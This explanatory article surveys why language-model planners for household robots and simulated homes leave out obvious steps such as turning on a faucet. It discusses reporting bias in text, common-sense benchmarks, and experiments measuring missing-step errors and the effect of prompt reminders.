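# Missing everyday knowledge in language-model planners for robots and household agents

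## What household planners must know without being told

A household planner is a program that turns a goal, such as "fill the kettle and boil water", into a sequence of actions for a robot or a character in a simulated home. Engineers used to write all the rules such a program needed by hand. Since about 2022, many research groups have instead used large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, or vision-language models, which also take in images. These models already have a lot of everyday knowledge, but they still miss things, typically facts that no adult would bother to mention to another. For example, a plan may have the robot carry an empty kettle to the stove or hold a cup under a faucet that is still off.

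### Goal in, actions out

Language models do high-level planning: they break "make a salad" into steps such as taking the lettuce out of the fridge. A separate program works out the arm's movements, as Wang, Karnik and colleagues explain in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025). The model's prompt mainly gives the goal, the objects in view and the actions the robot can perform. In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025), the planner receives a string as bare as "Visible objects: fridge, cabinet, countertop" and returns pairs of an action and an object, such as going to the microwave, opening it, putting the egg in, closing it and switching it on. A fuller prompt in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) gives 22 permitted actions, the room,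 two dozen objects (including a faucet, a sink, a keyboard and a couch), a goal, and solved examples to imitate.

Much of what a model writes is useless to a robot if the model hasn't been given the list of permitted actions. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models of the time, for plans covering 88 household tasks. The plans read well, but only 18% ran in the simulator. The share rose to 79% once the researchers swapped each step for the closest permitted action and showed the model a solved task similar to the new one, though human judges then rated the plans as correct less often. A plan can run without completing its task, and Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that wanders aimlessly round the house.

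An open-loop planner writes its whole plan before the robot moves and never revises it. A closed-loop planner gets feedback on what happened and plans again at least once. At the extreme, it chooses one action, sees the result, and then chooses the next. The basic prompt in *CausGround* (2026) works this way, asking for exactly one action based on the current image, the instruction and the history so far. The image doesn't show a sink's water supply, so the model still has to rely on background knowledge.

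A blocked action gives a closed-loop planner a chance to make up for a missing fact, though how much this helps is unclear. Wang and colleagues had three vision-language models rearrange cubes, fruit and kitchen objects in four settings, with 50 random starting layouts in each. Replanning after a failed action raised the share of trials that ended with every object in its place in all twelve pairings of model and setting, by 21.7% on average. It did not raise the share of plans that obeyed the task's logical rules, such as which object has to move first. That share was higher with replanning in one pairing and lower in three, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having only one chance to replan. It may also be because a collision stops the arm and so triggers a new plan, while a logical mistake often doesn't stop it.

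### The kettle as a rule

Planning researchers write each action as a rule with two parts. A precondition is what must be true before an action can start or will work. An effect is what the action changes in the world. For the kettle, filling looks like this:

```
action fill(kettle, place)
  preconditions:
    holding(kettle)
    lid_open(kettle)
    at(robot, place)
    water_source(place)
    faucet_on(place)
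  effect:
    contains_water(kettle)
```

The instruction "fill the kettle and boil water" leaves out the lid and the faucet. Both are unstated conditions because the goal still implies them. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar rule for a cup: the robot must be holding it, and it must be empty. The paper's seven-step plan for serving water starts with finding the cup, ends with setting it on the dining table, and includes turning on the faucet.

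The line `water_source(place)` depends on a functional fact, meaning what an ordinary object or place is for or can supply. If the prompt lists "sink, counter, stove", a robot can stand at any of the three, but nothing in the list indicates which one supplies water. The planner has to add `water_source(sink)` from what it learned in training.

Some researchers specify in advance where water comes from. The rule that Ding and colleagues wrote accepts only objects of the type "faucet". The cooking tasks in *InterPreT* (2024) come with an object list that describes the faucet as something from which a container can get water. *ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) gives its planner only part of this help. Its software marks certain objects as water sources and allows a held object to be filled only if a visible source is on, but the planner receives the kitchen inventory as a string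 of labels such as Sink_1, Faucet_1, Toaster_1 and Tomato_1. Comparisons of planners' scores have to allow for these differences in help, even when the task is the same.

An affordance is what an object, in its present state, allows an agent to do with it, so it is narrower than a functional fact. Sinks generally supply water, but a sink full of pans may leave no room for the kettle, and a kettle cannot be filled while its lid is shut. Ding and colleagues asked 112 crowdworkers what might go wrong in a dozen household tasks. For serving water, the answers came down to 15 distinct situations, including a broken glass, a faucet with no water and a faucet that will not turn on. In all three, it is still true that faucets generally supply water, but the water does not get served.

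Boiling requires a kettle that contains water, and the kettle contains water only as an effect of filling it. A planner therefore needs state tracking, an accurate account of where things are and what condition they are in as the plan proceeds. If the plan skips the filling, the robot can still put the kettle on the burner and light the burner. This is a latent failure, a mistake that blocks no action at the time but spoils the result later, so a closed-loop planner has nothing to react to.

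Hand-written planning programs fail differently when their rules omit a necessary action. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, deleted the action that starts a microwave from a set of rules and asked Fast Downward, a standard planning program, for a way to heat soup. The program correctly reported that no plan existed under those rules and gave no reason. Given the same rules, the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified the missing action and wrote a plan that included it. But a language model will usually produce some plan, and Ding and colleagues warn that the plan may be invalid with no sign that anything is wrong.

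### Where researchers test the planners

Most of the experiments take place in simulated homes, where leaving a faucet running does no damage and software can check every step. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) provides a set of furnished 3D homes in which a character carries out short programs, such as walking to the television, switching it on, walking to the sofa, sitting down and watching. Crowdworkers wrote the 2,821 reference programs, which average 11.6 steps. Although they were writing for a robot and were told to include every step, 8 of 100 sampled programs lacked a crucial one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

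*AI2-THOR* (2017) is another 3D environment, with objects whose state an agent can change. *IQA* (2017) describes it as 120 near-photorealistic rooms with fridges that open and stoves that turn on. *ALFWorld* (2020) converts household tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark set in AI2-THOR homes, into text. The agent reads a description of the room and replies with a command. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten commands for this world, and one of them, "clean [object] with [object]", covers every step of washing. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is also text only. It has a house of ten locations with up to 200 types of object, and 30 tasks from elementary science, including boiling. Stoves must be activated, and heat passes gradually from one thing to another. The best agent in 2022 scored 0.03 out of 1 on boiling,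 and agents then had trouble even with storing liquids in containers.

### One missing step, four possible causes

Ding and colleagues also ran the planning method of Huang and colleagues with a later GPT-3 model. In one of the resulting plans, the robot finds a cup, walks to the sink, "grabs" water and pours it into the cup, all without turning on the faucet. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example is still instructive because the failure to get water doesn't show what caused it. Four different faults can produce the same failure, and each needs its own remedy.

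A planner's knowledge of real homes may be wrong for the simulator it is tested in. According to the rules in *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025), an empty mug in a running coffee machine in AI2-THOR fills with hot coffee by itself, and the rule mentions neither water nor beans. The order of steps can differ too. A person can hold a kettle in one hand and turn on the tap with the other, but the rules that Rivera and colleagues list for switching things on require an empty hand, so the agent must turn on the faucet before picking up the kettle. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), that order causes a spill about one time step after the faucet comes on, because there is no jug beneath it. More knowledge of real kitchens would not help in either case. The remedy is to put the simulator's own rules in the prompt or to change the simulator.

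**The planner loses track of the state of things.** Ding and colleagues report a plan from ProgPrompt, a method in which the model writes its plan as a computer program, that includes every necessary step but fills the glass before turning on the faucet. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, describe related errors across 18 models, including plans that open the same box twice or leave out standing up when the character is sitting down. To avoid these errors, the planner needs a reliable record of the state, either from the simulator after each action or from a separate program that checks each step against its preconditions. Reminding it that sinks supply water would not help.

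**The model can state the fact but does not use it when planning.** Asking for the fact separately from any plan can test for this. Rivera and colleagues ran a similar test by having a language model list the preconditions of ten actions, and 37 of its 38 answers matched an expert's list of 42. Yet their basic agent, using Llama 3.1 70B, finished only 2 of 40 moderate and hard household tasks. It finished 5 when a checker reported unmet preconditions, and 10 when a search procedure was added as well. These numbers are small. The checker's messages conveyed the current state as well as the rule, so part of the gain may come from help with state tracking.

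Li and colleagues found that in BEHAVIOR, another household simulator, plans by GPT-4o lacked a needed step in 36% of 100 tasks, compared with 6% for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. This would fit the idea that models have the knowledge but use it more reliably when they can reason first, though the two models also differ in other ways. If that is the problem, simple prompt changes are worth trying first, such as telling the model to list preconditions before acting or stating the missing fact. For example, a prompt in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) includes the rule that the robot should go to an item before interacting with it, unless it is already holding the item.

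**The model never learned the fact.** It is hard to believe that any current model lacks basic facts about sinks, and asking it directly would settle the question. A model is more likely to lack facts about a particular home. Ding and colleagues note that a language model can describe how to serve water but cannot tell which containers the robot has, or whether the water in this house comes from a tap or a bottle. Telling the model to think harder cannot supply a missing fact. The fact has to come from looking around the kitchen, from retrieval (finding stored rules, documents or past experiences and adding them to the prompt), or from fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Models are most likely to lack facts that people seldom write down. The most ordinary facts are the most likely to go unwritten because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already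 know.

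## Why written text leaves out everyday facts

A novelist who sends a character to fill the kettle does not mention that the sink has running water. This kind of omission, called reporting bias, makes it harder for a program to learn everyday facts from text.

### Counting what people mention

Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured the effect in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997. These counts make it hard to accept that the more often people write something, the likelier it is to be true, as many programs of the time assumed when gathering general knowledge from text.

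For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could set the counts beside official figures for the United States in 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column, mentions divided by crashes, is only a rough index because web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries. But the gap between 0.4 and 7,276 is far too large for that to explain.

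Put generally, the chance that a piece of text is about some kind of event is not the chance that the event happens. Let P(e) be the share of all events that are of kind e, and let r(e) be the average number of times people write about one such event. The share of mentions that go to e is then:

```
Q(e) = r(e) × P(e) / [sum of r(x) × P(x) over all kinds of event x]
```

Q matches P only if r is the same for every kind of event. For plane crashes and motorcycle crashes, r differs by a factor of about 2,700. A program that estimated frequency from mentions would conclude that plane crashes are more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes, when there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash.

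Gordon and Van Durme trace the distortion to two habits. Writers follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, giving as much information as their audience needs and no more, and they try to be interesting. So they are more likely to mention that a pencil is blue than that it is yellow, though they also skip unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that some knowledge, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach, is hardly ever written down because people are born with it or learn it before they can speak. The fact that water comes out of a tap may belong in this group too, since small children see it happen long before they read about it.

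But this argument does not fully explain why a planner misses a step, because the counts show only that text misrepresents how common things are, not that ordinary facts are absent. "Breathed" still appears 725,034 times, which is plenty for a program that only needs to learn that people breathe. Text also implies many facts that it never states. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people buy things with money, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a complaint that nothing came out of the kitchen tap indicates what taps are for.

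### Whether language models inherit the distortion

The programs of 2013 mostly collected statements one by one. Neural language models combine evidence from many passages, so they might recover facts that no passage states. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and compared the scores for different verbs with how often Americans do or experience those things in a lifetime. By their estimates, a person breathes 23,040 times a day, and one death in 229 is a murder.

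RoBERTa scored being murdered almost ten times as high as breathing. Shwartz and Choi also measured how far each set of scores was from real life using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Raw counts from web text had a divergence of 2.94, and all three models were further from real life, with RoBERTa at 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 at 3.77.

This result is less damaging to language models than it looks. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people rarely write "the person is breathing" unless there was some doubt about it. A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce this distortion but might still answer correctly when asked whether people breathe. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies but note that researchers often use them to estimate plausibility.

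In another test, Shwartz and Choi had the models continue a passage in which a man turned on the faucet, starting from "As a result". The original GPT model produced water running in a steady stream under one setting and water beginning to boil under another. A small version of GPT-2 produced "the fire broke out". The largest version had water gushing out of the sink but also, under a different setting, the man's blood spraying everywhere. On a standard set of questions that ask for the likelier cause or effect of an event, the best of these models got 61% right, against 55% for always giving the more common answer. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models had learned trivial facts that nobody had spelled out for them, but also exaggerated rare and newsworthy events. They cite earlier work in which models did better on what things are and what they are for than on how things look. The fact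 that a sink supplies water is about what a sink is for, so it is the kind of fact those models did better on.

Much of the follow-up work dealt with colour, where answers are easy to check. Shwartz and Choi had taken the correct colours from Wikipedia. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) argues that Wikipedia has a reporting bias of its own, and so it used people's answers instead. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models trained on images as well as text did better than text-only models, but that all of them still matched Wikipedia's colours more closely than people's. It also found that making the models larger did not help.

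Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, then tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that very large models can use text alone to overcome some types of reporting bias, namely those that come from words often appearing next to each other. The two findings on model size may conflict less than they seem, since earlier studies had mostly used small models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Some of the bias probably remains. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives reporting bias as one reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

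### Asking for the fact directly

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows an everyday fact is to ask it. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) does this with a large set of questions, each giving a goal and two possible methods. One question, for example, is whether to use a cotton swab or a toothpick to apply eyeshadow without a brush. People chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with about 77% for the best models of 2019 and 50% for guessing.

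By 2023, models had nearly mastered the easiest kind of question about household objects. Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents*, took 100 objects from the AI2-THOR simulator and asked people which of them suited each of 22 uses. They then put multiple-choice questions to language models, at three levels. At the first, the model only had to match an object to a use, for example choosing between a spatula and a stove burner as a source of heat. The second added a task. To reheat coffee, a toaster and a stove burner are both sources of heat, but only the burner is sensible. At the third level every option was a sensible object in a less than ideal state, such as dirty or temporarily in use, and the model had to pick the one that would cost the least time and trouble. The scores for PaLM and GPT-3.5, the two strongest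 models they tested, were as follows:

| What the model had to judge | PaLM, 2 options | GPT-3.5, 2 options | PaLM, 5 options | GPT-3.5, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object for a use | 98.6% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Object for a use within a task | 90.0% | 88.8% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| Best of several objects in imperfect states | 70.2% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 28.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

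These models were much better at identifying what objects are for than at judging what a particular object could be used for in its current state. Some of the drop in performance may come from debatable answers, because the human annotators also agreed less often once a task was involved (81.0%, down from 89.2%). The smaller models also tended to choose the object people commonly use for a job even when it was unusable, which is roughly what one would expect of a model that relies on how often two words occur together.

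Agrawal and colleagues compiled a list of what objects are used for, which includes the sink under "washing" and "disposing". None of the list's 22 uses is supplying water, even though GPT-3.5 first proposed what each object was for and human annotators then assigned the uses. The omission shows only that this function is easy to leave out, not that anyone was ignorant of it.

The largest recent test of this kind is *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand. One half has 100 questions in each of 136 languages and dialects, often about local food or customs. The other half has 103 questions about ordinary physical matters, and native speakers checked the machine translations in 131 languages and dialects. In the updated results, which include the 2026 models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of these commercial systems averaged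 over 90% across languages on both halves. Native speakers answered the local questions in twelve languages and dialects and averaged about 95%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the translated questions correctly in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5.4 fell from 99% in Peruvian Spanish to 28% in Ekpeye. Since the questions are the same in each language, the models can hardly lack the facts. The low scores most likely come from poor comprehension of Ekpeye.

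The best models scored 92% and 95% on the translated questions in Lingala and Malagasy, so they could evidently read both languages. On the questions that native speakers had written about local life, the best scores were 72% and 76%, even though each question has only two options. *Global PIQA* takes this as a sign of weak cultural knowledge, and mentions elsewhere that everyday knowledge shared by a whole community often never reaches the web. The reporting-bias argument predicts this gap, but the evidence is thin, with 100 questions per language and no guarantee that the local questions are equally hard everywhere.

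The writers of tests like these also leave out facts that seem too obvious to write down. *Global PIQA* dropped questions that looked generic and extremely easy, such as whether heating water makes it hot or cold. This was reasonable, since every model would pass and the questions would not separate one model from another. But it means a score of 100% tells us little about the plainest facts. I expect current models would answer nearly all such questions correctly in English, but the published scores do not measure this.

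### Pictures, video and physical experience

Some researchers hold that no amount of text would be enough. Bisk and colleagues write that in physical domains "text is inherently limited due to reporting bias", and ask whether a system can learn to answer questions about those domains "without experiencing the physical world". Shwartz and Choi report a shared view in their field that learning from sources other than text is "the imperative next step". Gordon and Van Durme are more cautious, writing that reporting bias may at worst set "an upper bound" on what a program can learn from text. They suggest that a program could learn from video about blinking and breathing, which people rarely mention in writing.

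*Event knowledge in large language models* cites studies in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the patchy information about colour in what sighted people say. Like language models, people who depend on language for a fact seem to miss what it leaves out. The finding that some models did better on colour after training on images also supports this explanation.

However, colour is close to the best case for this view. A photograph shows that a banana is yellow, but a sink with the tap off looks the same whether or not its pipes work. Video of somebody filling a kettle at the sink would show that they do. But if a model learns from pictures through their captions, the captions may leave out the obvious just as other writing does. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* makes this point about objects that nearly always have the same colour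 or shape, since people seldom mention these properties even when they annotate an image. Physical experience could add something that neither text nor video supplies, such as how hard the tap in a particular kitchen is to turn, but nobody would expect a model to know that about one home in advance.

The claim is also now hard to test on the best models, because they no longer learn from text alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video among the training data, along with web documents and code. Gemini 3 Pro's successor got a perfect score in English, which shows that whatever mixture of data Google used was enough to answer those 103 questions without a body, but not whether text alone would have been enough.

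### Knowing the answer and writing the step

Recipes, appliance manuals and how-to pages do mention taps and sinks. Of the 146 groups who wrote questions about everyday facts for *Global PIQA*, 29 drew on websites and other material such as recipe blogs, DIY pages and how-to books. The training data of a model trained on much of the web therefore includes many descriptions of filling pots, so when a plan leaves out the tap, missing text cannot be the whole explanation.

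A language model that answers questions about everyday facts correctly may still plan badly. The models that Rivera and colleagues tested listed preconditions well but failed at most household tasks. A model may correctly answer that a car wash requires a car and still suggest walking there.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked more broadly what quiz scores predict. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four popular common-sense quizzes (including PIQA), revised versions of those quizzes, and eight other tasks. One of the eight, TRIP, requires a model to track physical changes through a sequence of events and work out the preconditions and consequences of actions. It is the closest of the eight to household planning, but it is a multiple-choice test and doesn't require the model to write a plan.

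TRIP was one of the two tasks that the quizzes predicted best. When Gevers and Daelemans tried to predict the accuracy of a family of models from the other five families, model size and scores on tests unrelated to common sense explained about 4% of the variation in TRIP accuracy. Adding the quiz scores raised this to 45%. Yet once they controlled for size, family and general ability together, no correlation between a quiz and a task remained statistically significant, though with only 23 models, a real link could easily go undetected. A model's rank shifted by six places on average between a quiz and a task, and the top three models on a quiz were rarely the top three on a task. Choosing a planner by its PIQA score would therefore be quite risky, at least among open models of this size.

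Reporting bias may still matter when the model writes the plan. Instructions for people are full of omissions, because a recipe that says to boil the pasta leaves it to the cook to fill the pot. Even Puig and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were writing for a robot, sometimes left out a crucial step. A model that learned what a plan looks like from such instructions would tend to skip the same steps, even if it could correctly answer that the water comes from the sink. None of the experiments above tests this directly, but if it is right, a reminder in the prompt should help even a model that answers correctly when asked.

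## Washing a plate in a simulated home: what one added sentence changes

In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (January 2025), Andrey Borro and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested a reminder of this kind. They had a language model steer an agent through ten chores in a simulated home, including washing a plate. The agent washed the plate in 5 of 150 runs. When they added "don't forget to turn on the faucet!" to the task, it succeeded in 104 of 150.

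### Picking from a list of possible actions

Borro and colleagues wrote planning rules from VirtualHome's documentation instead of running the simulator. They kept its action language and took the starting state of each task from its homes, which contain about 450 objects. The ten tasks came from the tests of ProgPrompt, the method that writes a plan as a computer program, and range from turning off a light to bringing a coffeepot and a cupcake to the coffee table. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from July 2024, made all the decisions.

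At each step, the software listed every possible action. There were several hundred, mostly of the form "walk to the candle", so the model saw them in batches of 100. It picked the most promising action in each batch and then chose one of those picks. The software applied that action and updated the state of the home, and the process repeated for up to 20 actions. A run counted as a success if the home reached a state that met conditions Borro and colleagues had written in advance. The model never saw these conditions.

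They ran each task in three versions, 50 times per version. In one version the model had only the task, its past actions and the list. In the other two it first wrote a guide, a rough plan for the whole task, which stayed in the prompt while it chose its actions. The guide was in English ("Pick up the coffeepot") in one of these versions and in the simulator's language ("grab coffeepot") in the other.

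On average, the agent succeeded in 41% of runs without a guide, 65% with an English guide and 69% with a guide in the simulator's language. The best ProgPrompt setup succeeded in 47% on the same tasks. With a guide in the simulator's language, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs on seven of the tasks but only 5% on the other three, which were washing the plate, throwing away an apple and brushing teeth.

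The model could choose only from a list of possible actions, so every plan ran from start to finish. But the model also never got the feedback that a blocked action gives. Washing the plate wasn't listed until its preconditions held, and the list didn't explain why it was missing. The prompt reminded the model to walk to an object before interacting with it, but gave no similar advice about faucets.

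### The plate, the sink and the faucet

Under Borro and colleagues' rules, the agent can wash a plate if it is holding the plate next to a sink with the property "filled". The sink gets this property when the agent switches on its faucet, which is a separate object. Walking to any object takes the agent away from all the others. A plan that should work is therefore to walk to the plate, pick it up, walk to the faucet, switch it on, walk to the sink and wash the plate.

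The table gives the share of runs that succeeded on the three hard tasks, before and after each change:

| Task | No guide | Guide in simulator's language | Guide in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the plate | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| with a reminder to turn on the faucet | 68% | 84% | 56% |
| Throw away the apple | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| with a hint to put the apple in the bin | 40% | 88% | 100% |
| with the "drop" action removed | 68% | 100% | 100% |
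| Brush teeth | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| with a hint about needing a free hand | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| with the toothpaste already open | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The reminder about the faucet clearly works, but it is less clear which problem it fixes. Borro and colleagues blame the way the simulator separates the sink from its faucet. If they are right, the model's knowledge of kitchens is sound but doesn't fit this one, because people talk about washing a plate in the sink without mentioning the faucet. The other possibility is that the model could have stated that the faucet must be on, but did not use that fact when choosing actions.

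A separate experiment of theirs favours the second explanation. They gave the model that wrote the guide a list of everything in the home, with properties and current states. The list included a faucet that had a switch and was off. Success on the plate rose only from 2% to 18%, compared with 84% with the reminder. So information that the faucet was a separate object, and off, helped little without a sentence telling the model to act on it. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the faucet was one entry among hundreds, and the model had the list only while it was writing the guide.

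It would also have helped if Borro and colleagues had asked the model directly what washing a plate requires, or had started some runs with the sink already filled. They made similar changes to the starting conditions for the apple and the toothpaste, but not for the plate.

Because the reminder names the missing step, a model could follow it without any knowledge of what a faucet does. The improvement therefore cannot show whether the model had that knowledge. A harder test would give only the fact, for instance that the sink's water comes from the faucet, and leave the model to work out the action. Borro and colleagues also did not check whether the reminder misleads the agent on tasks where the faucet should stay off.

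Even with the reminder, 16% to 44% of the runs failed. The difference in success rate between the two kinds of guide, 84% against 56%, is too large to be chance with 50 runs each, but its cause is unclear. A guide in the simulator's language may have helped because it could name the switch-on action in nearly the same words as the list.

### The apple and the toothpaste

To throw away the apple, the model usually planned to pick it up, open the bin and drop it. This would work in a real home, but in the simulator "drop" only ends the agent's hold on the object. The success conditions require the apple to be inside the bin, and only the action "put in" places it there. The failure is latent because dropping the apple doesn't block any later action.

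Deleting "drop" from the set of actions worked better than the hint in two of the versions and equally well in the third, where both reached 100%. The deletion gave the model no new knowledge. Borro and colleagues think the model already understood that the apple should end up in the bin but had trouble with the simulator's rules.

Brushing teeth failed for a different reason. The toothpaste tube starts closed, and the agent can open it only by holding it in one hand with the other hand empty. The model usually had the agent pick up both the toothbrush and the tube, so opening the tube was no longer on the list of actions. Real people can unscrew a cap while holding a toothbrush, so the failure is again partly due to the simulator. But even when the hint told the model about the free hand, success without a guide rose only from 12% to 28%, while leaving the tube open raised it to 100%.

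The most likely explanation is poor state tracking. To use the hint, the model has to keep track of what is in each hand and leave the toothbrush for later, while choosing one action at a time. Borro and colleagues also suspect that the model failed to work this out, rather than failing to understand the rule. Poor state tracking would explain why the hint did best (66%) with an English guide, which lets the model settle the order of steps beforehand. But a guide in the simulator's language should then have helped as much, and the hint reached only 34% with that guide.

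The agent doesn't seem to have failed any of the three tasks because the model had never learned a fact. But people who already knew why the agent was failing wrote the hints for these specific tasks. The user of a household robot would have to guess in advance which sentence it needed.

### Telling the model more about the house

Giving the planner more information about the home did not help on average in this experiment. With guides in the simulator's language, success fell from 69% to 57% when the guide writer received a bare list of the home's objects. Two tasks account for the fall. Success at making toast dropped from 100% to 22%, and success at bringing the coffeepot and the cupcake to the coffee table dropped from 100% to 24%. Adding fixed properties to the list, such as whether an object opens or has a switch, raised the average to 67%, and adding current states returned it to 69%.

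The extra detail did help with brushing teeth, where success rose from 10% to 46% once the list included current states. Long descriptions seem useful when a task depends on an object's state and can be distracting when it doesn't. A single sentence about the right object worked better than either list, but writing it required knowing which object mattered.

Borro and colleagues also changed the home so that the television was already on and the fridge, microwave and bin were open. They tried four tasks there: watching television, throwing away the apple, putting salmon in the fridge and microwaving salmon. When the guides were followed directly as plans, without choosing from lists, they succeeded in 48% of runs on these tasks in the normal home and in none in the altered home. A plan that begins by opening the fridge presumably fails at once if the fridge is already open.

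When the model used the same guides only as advice and chose each action from the list, it did nearly as well as before, at 66% compared with 69%. The list never includes opening a fridge that is already open, so the model skips that step. The largest drop was in watching television, from 98% to 64%.

Even when the guide writer's list included the objects' current states, the guides on their own solved only one of the four tasks, putting the salmon in the fridge, and did so in 52% of runs. The model was told that the television was on and the microwave was open, but it still wrote plans that did not work. More facts in the prompt won't fix that kind of error. Letting software rule out impossible actions at each step worked much better.

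### Sorting the mistakes of 18 models

Borro and colleagues tested one small model on ten tasks. Li and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier on their benchmark, *Embodied Agent Interface*, which has 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR. The reference plans average about 9 steps in VirtualHome and 15 in BEHAVIOR.

The benchmark separately tests whether a model can turn an instruction into a formal goal, break a goal into intermediate states, write a sequence of actions, and state the preconditions and effects of individual actions. When writing the sequence of actions, the model receives the starting state, the formal goal and the rules for how actions change the world. It therefore has more information than Borro and colleagues' agent, which had no access to the simulator's rules.

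Software then runs the plan and sorts the failures. A missing step leaves a precondition unmet, as when the agent tries to take something out of a closed box. An additional step aims at something the agent has already achieved. Steps may also come in the wrong order. An affordance error means using an object in a way it never allows, such as grasping something that nobody could pick up. Affordance errors don't depend on an object's current state, so trying to wash a plate with the faucet off would count as a missing step.

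Li and colleagues put errors that stop a plan from running at 45.2% overall, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for additional ones. When models wrote sequences of actions, the shares of plans with missing steps and affordance errors were:

| Model | Missing step, VirtualHome | Affordance error, VirtualHome | Missing step, BEHAVIOR | Affordance error, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4% | 1.6% | 25% | 1% |
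| Claude 3 Opus | 12.8% | 0.3% | 35% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.1% | 0.0% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 0.0% | 36% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.2% | 0.0% | 38% | 3% |
| o1-mini | 17.7% | 0.3% | 17% | 6% |
| o1-preview | 12.1% | 0.3% | 6% | 2% |

Models rarely mistook an object's type but much more often neglected its state, which matches the quiz results of Agrawal and colleagues. The low figure for Llama 3 70B in VirtualHome does not mean it planned better, since another 14% of its plans there named objects or actions that do not exist.

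o1-preview's advantage in BEHAVIOR did not carry over to VirtualHome, where it left out steps nearly as often as the other models and completed 65% of tasks, against 72% for GPT-4o. Many of its plans failed simply because they named things the simulator does not contain.

When models had to write the preconditions and effects themselves, they tended to leave object states out of the preconditions and put too many into the effects. A washing rule that doesn't require the faucet to be running would be an error of the first kind. Li and colleagues connect some of the errors to reporting bias. For the task "serve a meal", every model set the goal of having the chicken on the table, but the benchmark required it to be on a plate. People do say "put the chicken on the table" and expect the listener to assume the plate. The paper's other example is less convincing. For cleaning sneakers, every model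 omitted the condition that the shoes end up on the floor, but a person would also consider the job done if the clean shoes were on a shelf.

### What newer models scored

In 2025 the benchmark became a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with 58 teams and a hidden test set of 4,745 instructions. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the winners' results alongside those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no solved examples or extra help. *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026) describes an entry that used GPT-4.1 for BEHAVIOR and GPT-4.1-mini for VirtualHome with the official prompts, corrected only badly formatted answers, and came 18th.

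The next table gives the share of action sequences that ran to the end and the share that also reached the goal. The 2024 rows come from the earlier test set, so small differences between years mean little.

| System | VirtualHome: ran | VirtualHome: reached goal | BEHAVIOR: ran | BEHAVIOR: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 81.3% | 71.5% | 53% | 47% |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 72.5% | 65.2% | 91% | 81% |
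| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra help | 81.9% | 67.6% | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (VirtualHome), GPT-4.1 (BEHAVIOR) | 79.6% | 68.9% | 83% | 75% |
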